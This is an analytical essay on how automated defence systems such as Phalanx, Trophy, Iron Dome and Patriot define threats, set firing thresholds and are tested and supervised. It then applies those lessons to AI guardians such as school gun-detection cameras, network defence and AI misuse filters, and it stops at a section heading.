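An operator who has only a few seconds to veto firing must rely on what they already know. They can stop the gun almost at once if they have just heard that a friendly helicopter is approaching from the north, but they will not have time to find out what an unidentified object is.

People can make decisions about an active protection system's response to a rocket only before the rocket is fired. A tank commander can choose whether to switch the system on and, in some designs, which directions it covers.

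### Two ships whose defences were off

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, the first from about 22 nautical miles and the second from about 15, killing 37 sailors. At 300 metres per second, the missiles would have taken about 136 and 93 seconds to reach the ship. But the crew did not detect either missile on radar, and a lookout saw the first only moments before it hit. The ship's Phalanx was on standby, and the crew had no time to activate it.

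The US Navy's investigators concluded that the rules had allowed the Stark to defend itself without waiting for the first hit. They blamed the captain and several officers for not getting the ship ready. Nobody can know whether the gun would have stopped both missiles, since it had never faced a hostile one, but in automatic mode it would at least have been searching with its own radar. It would not have endangered the Iraqi jet, which was many times farther away than the gun could reach. Automatic mode would, however, have endangered the helicopters and other friendly aircraft that came close to the ship on quiet days.

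On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, an anti-ship missile fired from the Lebanese coast hit the Israeli corvette Hanit, killing four sailors. The ship was about ten nautical miles off Beirut, a distance the missile could cover in roughly a minute. The ship carried interceptor missiles and a Phalanx, but its defences were not active. The Israeli military's inquiry traced this largely to a belief that Hezbollah had no such missile, although naval intelligence had earlier indications that it might.

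After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado over Kuwait, the British board of inquiry was probably right to want threat criteria that matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Hanit is a counterexample, because the Israeli navy in effect matched its readiness to the weapons it mistakenly thought Hezbollah was limited to. Using intelligence to narrow the definition of a threat reduces false alarms, but it also means missing threats from any weapon the intelligence didn't cover.

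#### Why commanders leave a guard off

Attacks are rare, but an automatic gun is dangerous to friendly aircraft the whole time it is on. If a ship patrols for 100 days and is under attack for ten minutes, a gun left in automatic mode has a legitimate target for only 1/14,400 of that time. Each passing helicopter could set off a false alarm. Keeping the gun on standby also protects sailors working on it or near its barrel.

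This is sensible if a warning arrives before the missile does. Both ships were in waters where there was fighting, but neither crew expected to be attacked. Their threat definitions depended on a human forecast of when an attack was likely. The forecast was wrong, so the guns' ability to recognise a missile made no difference.

Commanders can also choose the advise mode, in which the radar keeps searching and alerts the crew, but the gun does not fire unless the crew orders it to. This mode adds little risk, and an alert might have helped the Stark a great deal. An alert would help less against a missile that leaves the operator only a few seconds to respond, or on a ship where nobody believes it.

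### Which of these weapons count as autonomous

Governments have argued for more than a decade about rules for autonomous weapons, including whether guard systems count as such weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) compares the main definitions. The US definition covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, so Phalanx in automatic mode counts even if a sailor is watching and ready to stop it.

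The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use much the same definition, which is broad enough to include missile interceptors and even landmines. Lundgren and Wood point out that a literal reading also covers attack dogs and human soldiers, since an army can treat them as parts of a larger weapon system.

In 2017 Britain's defence ministry went to the other extreme, counting a system as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No ship gun or tank defence can do this. The government could therefore declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, even though its warships carried Phalanx. The ministry has since softened the definition. Lundgren and Wood object to writing definitions to allow such claims. They are right that this makes debate harder, because a government can then support a ban that affects none of its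 own weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks went years without an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In 2026 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on one, which covers weapons that can pick out and attack a target without an operator stepping in, if the attack can kill someone. Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. Even if debris is ignored, Phalanx would probably fit the definition, because one killed the four people aboard the Learjet off Taiwan. The word "lethal" therefore does not clearly exclude weapons designed to hit only objects.

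### The rules and proposals

#### The American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy and replaced a 2012 version. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and it gives guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them.

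The directive exempts some local defences from that review. A weapon can qualify if an operator supervises it, it selects objects rather than people as targets, and it protects a base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Phalanx and Trophy fit this description well, but a sentry gun that fired on people by itself would not qualify.

The exemption limits the type of target and the place, and these limits have made tank protection systems comparatively safe. It also requires supervision, which is a weaker safeguard. A tank crew can switch Trophy off, but it cannot intervene between the detection of a rocket and the launch of an interceptor, so it can only prevent mistakes after the first.

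On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. No updated text appeared to be public by early December. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing categories instead of replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, would extend the definition to the software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them. On a networked ship, the definition could then cover the command system as well as the gun.

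#### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, such as weapons that keep learning after activation. Other autonomous weapons, including ship guns and vehicle defences, would remain legal, but the treaty would limit their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and the situations in which forces use them. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

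The ICRC's legal argument is that an attack begins when a person switches the weapon on, because that is the last point at which a human can judge whether the attack is lawful. The commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever in the area it happens, for as long as the weapon is active. This is easier when fewer things can match the target profile. A commander can reasonably make that judgement for an hour in an empty stretch of ocean, but would need much better knowledge of the traffic to make it near a busy airport.

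The ICRC also acknowledges that militaries already impose many of these limits. Most autonomous weapons in use attack objects such as missiles, in places without civilians, and are supervised by an operator who can cancel or suspend the attack. But its proposal would be stricter than current practice because it would confine these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Applied literally, that could rule out Trophy in a town, the land version of Phalanx over Baghdad and perhaps a ship's gun in a crowded strait. Civilians there may be safer with the defence on than off, because the incoming missile or rocket would also endanger them. A treaty would need to define how close a civilian has to be before the weapon must be switched off.

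#### The talks in Geneva

The members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. On 21 November, after a night of negotiation, the members agreed to spend up to two more years developing rules and left open whether those rules would be binding.

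In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a proposal to "negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By two in the morning on the last day, the proposal was to negotiate an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and the final text replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls the outcome a failure, while the meeting's Swiss chair called it a significant achievement.

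The agreement does not yet change anything for owners of ship guns and vehicle defences. The existing laws of war still apply, but no new treaty limits where these systems may operate, for how long, or with how much supervision.

### Does supervision give people control?

Militaries that use these systems can make a strong case that bounded autonomy works. They chose targets that rarely have people aboard, confined the weapons to the space around whatever they protect, and kept someone nearby who could switch them off. Phalanx stopped a missile within about a mile of the USS Gravely, and Trophy has intercepted thousands of rockets and missiles by the Israeli military's estimate. Phalanx accidents are known to have killed six people in more than four decades. Requiring a human decision for each shot would not protect anyone if it made the weapon too slow to work.

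This argument is more convincing for vehicle defences, which meet few harmless objects that resemble a rocket, than for Phalanx near friendly aircraft, where safety depends on crews keeping the two apart. The figure of six deaths also leaves out longer-range systems, whose mistakes have killed far more people.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, draw the opposite lesson from decades of automated air defence. They catalogued 28 systems and studied several failures, including the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, the Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and the aircraft that Patriot shot down. They argue that control has become meaningless because operators cannot deliberate at the speed of these machines, and because each new automatic function has left people with less to decide. Operators now mostly watch weapons they once controlled, but when the system makes a mistake they have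 to catch it within seconds, a job Bode and Watts describe as "minimal but impossibly complex".

Their larger concern is that each generation of equipment makes a smaller human role seem normal, although no government openly decided that it should be. Diplomats may then agree on a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" and find that, in existing practice, the phrase already means only that someone is sitting near a button.

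Bode and Watts argue that real control requires three things besides the ability to abort. Operators have to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had poor communications and had been trained to trust the system, and it fell short on all three conditions.

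The three conditions fit longer-range air defence well, but a crew cannot question Trophy's choice in a third of a second. A law requiring all three at the moment of firing, as Bode and Watts appear to want, would prohibit one of the safest kinds of guard system. Crews could instead meet the conditions before switching the system on, by learning what it will fire at and checking who is nearby. This is the only control available against a rocket, though Bode and Watts would probably find it inadequate because they regard control at the point of use as decisive.

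Automation has changed how crews make mistakes, but a study of its failures cannot show that it has made mistakes more common. That would require a comparison with air defences in which people did all the aiming and deciding, and those also made terrible mistakes. On the night of 11 July 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily shot down 23 of 144 American transport planes carrying paratroopers.

#### When people trust the machine too much

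Laboratory evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it, supports part of Bode and Watts's argument. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, many followed it even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Students in a simulator have less training than a missile crew and much less at stake, so the size of the effect may differ, but the pattern resembles what happened with Patriot.

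Over-trust weakens the difference between advise mode and automatic mode. If an operator approves every recommendation within a second or two, the weapon fires on the same objects as it would by itself. Yet the ICRC's definition covers only the automatic mode, because it excludes tools that help a person decide. A crew's record may not reveal the problem, because if the machine is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who approves everything will be right just as often.

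People can also trust a machine too little. The South Korean guards who dismissed correct alarms on the border had presumably seen many false ones. With experience, operators seem to favour whichever answer is usually right, so they are least likely to check carefully in unusual cases.

#### When a veto makes matters worse

Some defenders of automatic fire argue that a human veto can add more mistakes than it removes. As an invented example, suppose an operator stops half of all false alarms but also wrongly stops one real engagement in ten.

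| Of 100 engagements the machine begins | Mistakes the veto prevents | Mistakes the veto causes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 real threats, 10 false alarms | 5 | 9 |
| 10 real threats, 90 false alarms | 45 | 1 |

The same operator does harm in the first case and much good in the second. Patriot made nine correct engagements and two mistakes in the 2003 war, which is closer to the first case. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, so counting them is not enough. Stopping a shot at one airliner may be worth letting several drones get closer, especially if the ship has another weapon to stop them.

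The Vincennes is the most familiar example of people doing worse than their equipment. The cruiser's computers recorded that the airliner was climbing, but its crew believed it was a fighter diving. The ship might still have fired in automatic mode, since the airliner was approaching and hadn't answered warnings, and the public record does not establish how an automatic rule would have treated those facts. The case supports giving crews clearer displays more than it supports removing people from the decision.

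A veto is most useful when most matches are harmless and there is time to look, as with a sentry gun on a quiet border and, to a lesser extent, a ship's gun facing small boats. It is least useful against a rocket, because almost every match is a real threat and no one can react in time. A missile approaching a ship falls between these cases, and how much the operator's 15 seconds help depends mostly on how much the crew already knows about the other aircraft nearby.

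## Setting the threshold, testing it and revising it

A human veto is more useful when most of the machine's matches are harmless. Whoever writes a threat definition has to choose a threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the system acts. The right choice depends on both the proportion of matches that are harmless and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The basic rule

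Let *p* be the chance that a detected object is a real threat, given everything the sensors have measured. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed threat. Acting is a mistake only if the object is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding fire is a mistake only if the object is a threat, so its average cost is *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

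*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose a missile could kill 200 sailors, and firing on a false alarm would kill the four people aboard a small aircraft. The ship should fire when the chance of a real threat is above 4/204, or about 2 percent. Now suppose a sentry gun that fired by mistake would kill one person, while each intruder it let past would cause only 0.01 deaths on average, because patrols catch nearly all of them. The gun should fire only when the chance that its target is an intruder is above about 99 percent. The table adds two variations, also with invented figures.

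| Decision | *F* | *M* | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship fires, with small aircraft nearby | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Ship fires, with an airliner carrying 290 people nearby | 290 | 200 | 59% |
| Sentry gun fires | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Sentry gun switches on a floodlight | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% |

A threshold therefore has to be set for a particular response in a particular place. One gun can need several thresholds, and a ship may need to change its threshold when it sails under an air route.

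The relative harm of the two errors also determines when a crude profile is good enough. On the ship in the first row, one missed missile is as bad as 50 false alarms. An extra condition in the profile is worth adding only if it prevents more than 50 false alarms for every missile it wrongly excludes, so a few broad tests may serve best. For the sentry gun, one false alarm is as bad as 100 missed intruders, so a condition that spares one farmer is worth having even if it lets 90 intruders through. Article 36 points out that narrow profiles can miss real targets whose sensor data don't quite fit, while crude ones need stricter control over where people use them.

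The estimates of harm are guesses, but the conclusion often holds even when they are far off. If an intruder were ten times as dangerous as assumed, the sentry gun's threshold would fall only to 91 percent. If the ship's gun stopped only half the missiles it fired at, firing would save half as many lives and the threshold would rise to about 4 percent.

The formula's more serious weakness is that it treats all deaths as interchangeable. It would let a captain shoot down 49 small aircraft, killing 196 people, to stop one missile that would have killed 200. The law doesn't permit this, because soldiers have to presume that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a 2 percent chance of a threat is hardly evidence. The people aboard the aircraft also have a right not to be killed for someone else's safety. The crew chooses the threshold and benefits from a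 low one, while the passengers bear the risk without having agreed to it. A commander can still use the formula to choose among thresholds that the law allows, but not to determine which thresholds are lawful.

### When real threats are rare

The other half of the problem is estimating *p*. Suppose a border sensor makes 10,000 detections, of which 5 are real intruders. If it flags 99 percent of intruders and 1 percent of harmless detections, it will flag about 5 intruders and about 100 animals, branches and farmers, so fewer than 1 alarm in 20 is real.

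Detecting more intruders would barely raise the proportion of alarms that are real, which would stay under 5 percent even if the sensor caught all 5. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that proportion to about a third. To reach the 99 percent required before the sentry gun fires, the sensor could wrongly flag only about one in 200,000 harmless detections.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. When break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful the software can be, and that rate may have to be as low as 1 in 100,000.

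An alarm that is right 5 percent of the time would justify firing in the first example, the ship, where the threshold was 2 percent. On the border, it justifies turning on a floodlight and checking again. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, an object that both checks flagged would be a real intruder about 83 percent of the time. A third check would raise this above 99 percent. Real checks are less independent, because a deer that looks like a crouching man on one camera may look like one on the next.

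*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on the same problem in computing, observes that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that include a waiting time. A border guard has time to wait, but a ship's crew with a missile seven seconds away does not.

### Guards who stop responding

People who receive mostly false alarms learn to discount them, as the South Korean border guards did when they dismissed correct alarms. The best-documented case comes from Y-12, a Tennessee site that processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the highly enriched uranium.

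The alarms worked, but according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched with a movable camera and didn't notice the trespassers, although it showed them. Officers who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work. A senior security official said that false alarms and too much reliance on stopgaps for broken equipment may have made the guards complacent. The Center for Public Integrity's *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex* goes further, reporting that later investigations found the people monitoring the sensors had learned to ignore them because of persistent false alarms, many caused by wildlife.

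Meanwhile, Y-12 was installing a new alarm system as part of a project costing more than $50 million. The new system was more sensitive but used the old sensors, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent when it came into use. *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), a follow-up audit by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, examined 27 months of records and found that more than 35 percent of the alarms operators handled were false or nuisance alarms. The operators said the distraction made them worse at their jobs.

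A more sensitive sensor can make a site less secure. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of National Nuclear Security Administration training slides for people who protect research reactors, defines the probability of detecting an intruder as the probability that the sensor raises an alarm multiplied by the probability that a person assesses the alarm correctly. If a sensor catches 99 percent of intruders but its false alarms lead guards to dismiss half of the real ones, the site detects about 50 percent of intruders. With a less sensitive sensor that catches 90 percent, and whose alarms guards assess correctly 90 percent of the time, the site detects 81 percent.

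### Iron Dome and the machine guns

Israel's Iron Dome fires interceptor missiles at short-range rockets. It predicts where each rocket will land and does not fire at those headed for open ground. On the night of 25 March 2018 it fired at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas exercise in Gaza.

Reports differ on how many interceptors Iron Dome launched in response to machine-gun fire. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, gives 10. TWZ's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* gives 11 in its headline, but the salvos it describes add up to 12. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, gives about 20. At roughly $50,000 each, the interceptors cost between $500,000 and $1 million in total. Sirens also sent tens of thousands of people to shelters, according to BICOM, a British research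 centre on Israel.

Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said there had been no human or technical error. The army had deliberately made the system more sensitive because of demonstrations planned along the Gaza border. To the system, the gunfire "acted like a ballistic missile in every way", and the crew had five seconds to decide.

TWZ found this explanation odd and suggested that the army might be hiding another cause to avoid revealing a weakness. Haimovich was hardly neutral, since he gave his conclusion the next day and was going to lead the inquiry. But his account is plausible because something similar had happened before. In November 2015, after upgrades had made Iron Dome highly sensitive, it launched an interceptor when there was gunfire inside Gaza but no rocket, according to Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile*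 (2015).

Even if Haimovich was right that the system and its crew did what they were supposed to, the army could still have chosen the wrong setting. He told reporters, "We don't take chances," which taken literally sets *F* at zero and means firing at everything. He also said, more reasonably, that the air force tries to balance sensitivity against unnecessary launches. If a rocket hitting a town did $20 million of harm and a false alarm cost $1 million, the threshold would be about 5 percent, and that setting would be sensible even if most launches were mistakes.

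That calculation leaves out the other effects of a false alarm. Gross notes that residents may take the next siren less seriously. He also reports that Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions in response, possibly because the army believed the gunfire had been aimed at Israel. Shelling can kill people, so *F* was probably much higher than the price of the interceptors.

### How many trials are enough

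To set a threshold well, designers need to know how often the system makes each kind of mistake, but they often have too few trials to find out. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is about 5 percent. So after 300 trials without a failure, designers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The 3/*n* limit on the Phalanx accident rate comes from the same calculation. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so designers would then need about 470 trials to make the same claim.

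Live trials rarely reach such numbers. The US Army's 46 live-fire tests of Trophy in 2017 could not have shown a miss rate below about 6 percent even if every interception had succeeded. Repeating a test doesn't always add much evidence. Three hundred shots at the same model of drone, on the same range in good weather, mostly show how the system handles that drone in those conditions.

Measuring false alarm rates takes far more trials, but the trials are much cheaper because harmless objects turn up by themselves. An army could leave 20 sentry guns running in a mode that can't fire. If each logged 100 harmless detections a day, they would collect 600,000 in 300 days. If none of those met the conditions for firing, and the detections were independent, the army could claim a false alarm rate below one in 200,000. It would have to record the uneventful hours as carefully as the alarms, or it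 wouldn't know how many harmless objects the guns had correctly ignored.

Near misses deserve as much care as accidents. An airliner that meets all of a gun's tests for a threat while the gun is on standby exposes the same fault in the definition as one that the gun shoots down. Near misses are also more common than accidents, so any worsening shows up in them sooner.

### Why staged targets are different

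Crews in trials usually know that an attack is coming. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes government auditors' findings on tests of Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes. Targets came from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an attack was about to begin when aircraft left the test range. They could work out the general direction, timing and type of the threats. The auditors finished their interviews before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, so hindsight didn't shape the answers.

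If the crew in a trial knows an attack is coming, it doesn't have to decide whether there is one. The trial can show that the system hits missiles, but it gives little evidence of whether the crew would recognise an airliner. Article 36 argues that tests should also look for unintended objects that match the system's target description. For example, it would be wrong to test a weapon that homes on engine heat only against armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles.

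Realistic trials can also be dangerous and expensive. Debris from a target hit at close range killed a man aboard the Antrim in 1983. A remotely controlled test ship lets missiles come close without risking a crew. The US defence secretary told the Navy to begin funding one for Aegis in fiscal year 2016 and again in 2017. DOT&E reported that the Navy at first complied, then withdrew all the money for the ship and for the aerial targets it needed.

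Routine checks can be even weaker. When Y-12 tested its security equipment, officials checked only that each device was sending a "feed", according to the 2012 inquiry. A feature on one device would probably have detected the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone, but it was broken, and nobody knew for how long.

### Learning from the Red Sea

After a US destroyer shot down three Houthi missiles on 19 October 2023, the Navy began revising its Aegis software and training while the attacks were still going on. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reports that ships sent in their radar and combat-system data after each engagement, with the crew's account of what had happened. A team of Navy, university and company engineers studied the data and advised the ships on tactics and how to configure their systems better. Ships preparing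 to deploy trained on the same scenarios.

The engineers also wrote small software changes so ships didn't have to wait for the next major version. The Abraham Lincoln's carrier group tested some of them before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the effort, said the changes had significantly increased capability but would not describe them.

In 2024, American warships received software updates over the air in combat for the first time, according to *Software-Defined Warships* (Sherbinin and Gray, 2025). Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that the Navy had used its feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days.

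This speed helps when the enemy keeps changing its weapons, but it also makes trial results go out of date. Three hundred perfect trials of one version don't establish the error rate of the next, because a change that helps the radar find slow drones may also make the system treat something harmless as a threat. Formal testing is years behind. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, says in *Aegis Modernization Program* that it has too little data to judge how effective two families of Aegis software are. It expects the Navy to finish testing them in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, although the Navy received the first ship with the newer software in June 2023. Engineers can partly close the gap by running each new version on recordings of old attacks and ordinary traffic, which is another reason to keep recordings of uneventful hours.

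The Navy also measures how quickly it updates its systems. In Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, two senior Navy Department officials call the speed of adaptation "a defining measure of readiness". They write that programs now report how long an update takes to deliver and certify, and how often feedback from the fleet changes the product. These figures are useful, but a program could do well on all of them while its false alarms got worse.

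The Gettysburg shot down an American jet 14 months after this effort began. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the strike group had done little about its failing identification equipment. A planned ten-day exercise to teach the ships to work together had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A process built around enemy attacks will mostly yield information about enemy weapons. When a ship briefly mislabels a friendly aircraft that then lands safely, there is no engagement to study.

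### Faults that people knew about

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that many military accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide how to develop the software. Usually, they have written the requirements, built the system and tested it before giving it to users. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Users get confusing displays, designers never learn how crews will use the system, and known faults stay in place.

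In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes, which used the Aegis system, believed that a climbing airliner was diving towards them. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalled screaming at his boss about it in the 1970s and losing the argument. He said the Navy's review of the software requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours.

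Patriot had two known faults. Operational testing had shown that it might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training before a battery shot down the Tornado in 2003. The other fault was a timing error that made tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran. It caused a missed threat in 1991, when an Iraqi missile hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A short trial would not have exposed this fault, because the error built up over hours of uneventful running.

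Y-12 also fits the pattern, though Ding does not discuss it. Users of the new alarm system had listed almost 200 problems by October 2011, 36 of them critical. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, the project manager put them off until the system was in use, and security officials were told to stop raising them at daily meetings.

Ding's remedy is to involve users early and revise often. He has less evidence that this prevents accidents than that the old method contributes to them. The one success he studies is software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where engineers working with users fixed an overload within 12 hours. That was a single 17-day operation, and the software didn't have to decide what to shoot at. Ding accepts that constant revision may be wrong for the most dangerous systems, such as nuclear command. The Gettysburg case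 also suggests that the ability to update software quickly is not enough, since the Navy could send new software to ships at sea and a known identification fault still went uncorrected.

### Who may change the settings

Crews and commanders can change some threat definitions without new software. Phalanx operators can adjust the gun's target speed limits, a consultant extended the radar range of the Cheng Kung's gun before it hit the Learjet, and the Israeli army made Iron Dome more sensitive for a few tense weeks.

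Some of this freedom is necessary. The British board that investigated the Tornado's loss wanted criteria that matched Iraq's weapons, and a single worldwide setting can't do that. But each change creates a definition that may never have been tested. Article 36 would allow users to switch between target profiles from one use to the next if somebody had approved each profile for that weapon and the commander understood it. It would not let the weapon change its own profile while operating, because the commander would then have judged the lawfulness of a rule that was no longer in force.

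The same principle could cover sensitivity. Engineers would test a few settings in advance, and a commander could choose only from those. Each change would go into the log with a name, a reason and an expiry date, since a setting that suits a week of expected attacks will cause needless false alarms if it is still in place months later.

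## Writing a threat definition for a more general AI guardian

Schools, hospitals and AI companies also run automated guards. An AI guardian is an AI system assigned to protect people, places or computer systems, with some power to act against what it classifies as dangerous. Somebody has to decide what such a system counts as a threat, how certain a detection must be before the system acts, and who may change the settings.

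In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Amitai and Oren Etzioni (2016) used the name "AI Guardians" more narrowly, for AI systems that oversee other AI systems. A guardian in a self-driving car, for example, might check that the car does not learn to speed by copying human drivers. They wanted every guardian to have an off switch, and they compared guardians to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable and far simpler than the wiring it protects, and which a person can trip in an emergency.

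One of their examples comes close to the wider meaning. If hackers kept breaking into a military contractor's computers, an "enforcer" would first warn the contractor. It would alert the contractor's clients or suspend its clearance only if the contractor ignored the warnings.

### How the newer guardians differ from weapons

Baltimore County, Maryland, has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert for software that searches images from about 9,500 school cameras for guns, according to The Baltimore Banner. If the software finds a possible gun, it alerts staff at the school and in the school system's central office.

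Security software for computer networks can disconnect a machine that shows signs of an attack. Microsoft Defender, for example, can isolate a computer so that it communicates only with the security service.

AI companies use filters to stop people from misusing their models. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests related to subjects such as cyberattacks and biology. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead, and the user sees a notice.

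| Condition | Ship and vehicle defences | School cameras | Network defence | Misuse filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few kinds of target | Missiles, rockets, some aircraft | Guns | Many kinds of attack, which keep changing | Harmful requests in any wording |
| Physical signs of danger | Speed and path | Shape and position of an object | None, only computer activity | None, only the meaning of text |
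| Civilians kept away | Often at sea, less so on land | No, almost everyone in view is harmless | No, staff use the machines all day | No, almost all users are harmless |
| Short reach | A few kilometres at most | One site, but an alert can bring armed police | Every connected machine | Every conversation with the model |
| Fixed place | The space around one ship or vehicle | School grounds | One organisation's network, including laptops at home | None |

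More of these conditions hold for school cameras than for the other two. The cameras look for one kind of object in known places, and hardly anyone except a police officer has a good reason to carry a gun in a school. But they check a very large number of harmless people. If each of the 9,500 cameras showed 100 people a day and the software wrongly flagged one view in 100,000, it would raise nine or ten false alarms every day.

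Like a sentry gun, a misuse filter has the problem of judging intent, but it has no physical target to locate. A medical student and a terrorist might ask the same question about a virus in the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against.

Network defence software can make the same mistake on thousands of computers because they run the same files, whereas two ship guns may meet different aircraft. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software identified a normal part of Windows as a virus. That one faulty profile caused computers in many organisations, including hospitals, to crash or lose their network connections.

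Mistakes by these guardians can also be easier to undo or less harmful than a gun's. A network guardian can reconnect a machine it disconnected by mistake, and a filter that passes a harmless question to a weaker model gives the user a somewhat worse answer and perhaps some annoyance. Under the threshold rule for ship and sentry guns, a guardian can act on weaker evidence when a mistaken response would do little harm.

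More general guardians can also use more context. Phalanx's published tests do not cover who launched an object, but a network guardian can look up whether a technician scheduled an update for that night, and a person reviewing a school camera can watch the minute before the alert. Because harmless cases arrive constantly, the owners of these systems can also measure false alarms much faster than a navy can.

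A phone alert does no harm by itself, but the advantage of using a reversible response is lost if people react to it in harmful ways they can't undo.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. He told The Baltimore Banner that he put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers arrived, pointed guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They made him kneel and handcuffed him, he said in a local television interview quoted in Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. The officers found only the bag.

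School officials later gave The Baltimore Banner a timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software sent an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 | Police arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

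The human review worked. Trained staff recognised the mistake within two minutes, 17 minutes before police arrived. But the cancellation reached the principal as a text message while the principal was enlarging the video on a phone. Maryland's education inspector general, who investigated the case, found that zooming in could cause someone to miss the message. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who had already cleared the grounds.

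The software had sent the original alert to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department. Fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to notify police, so an unreviewed alert was very weak evidence of a gun. Patrol officers heard that a person had a weapon, although the software had flagged only a possible gun. A crew on the Gettysburg similarly treated "unknown" jets as hostile.

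A joint statement by the school system and police, reprinted in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, described a "layered approach to security". Adding layers makes it more likely that somebody will catch a real gun, but it also gives more people the chance to raise an alarm. At Kenwood, those who cancelled the alert had no way to stop others from acting on it.

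#### What the software responded to

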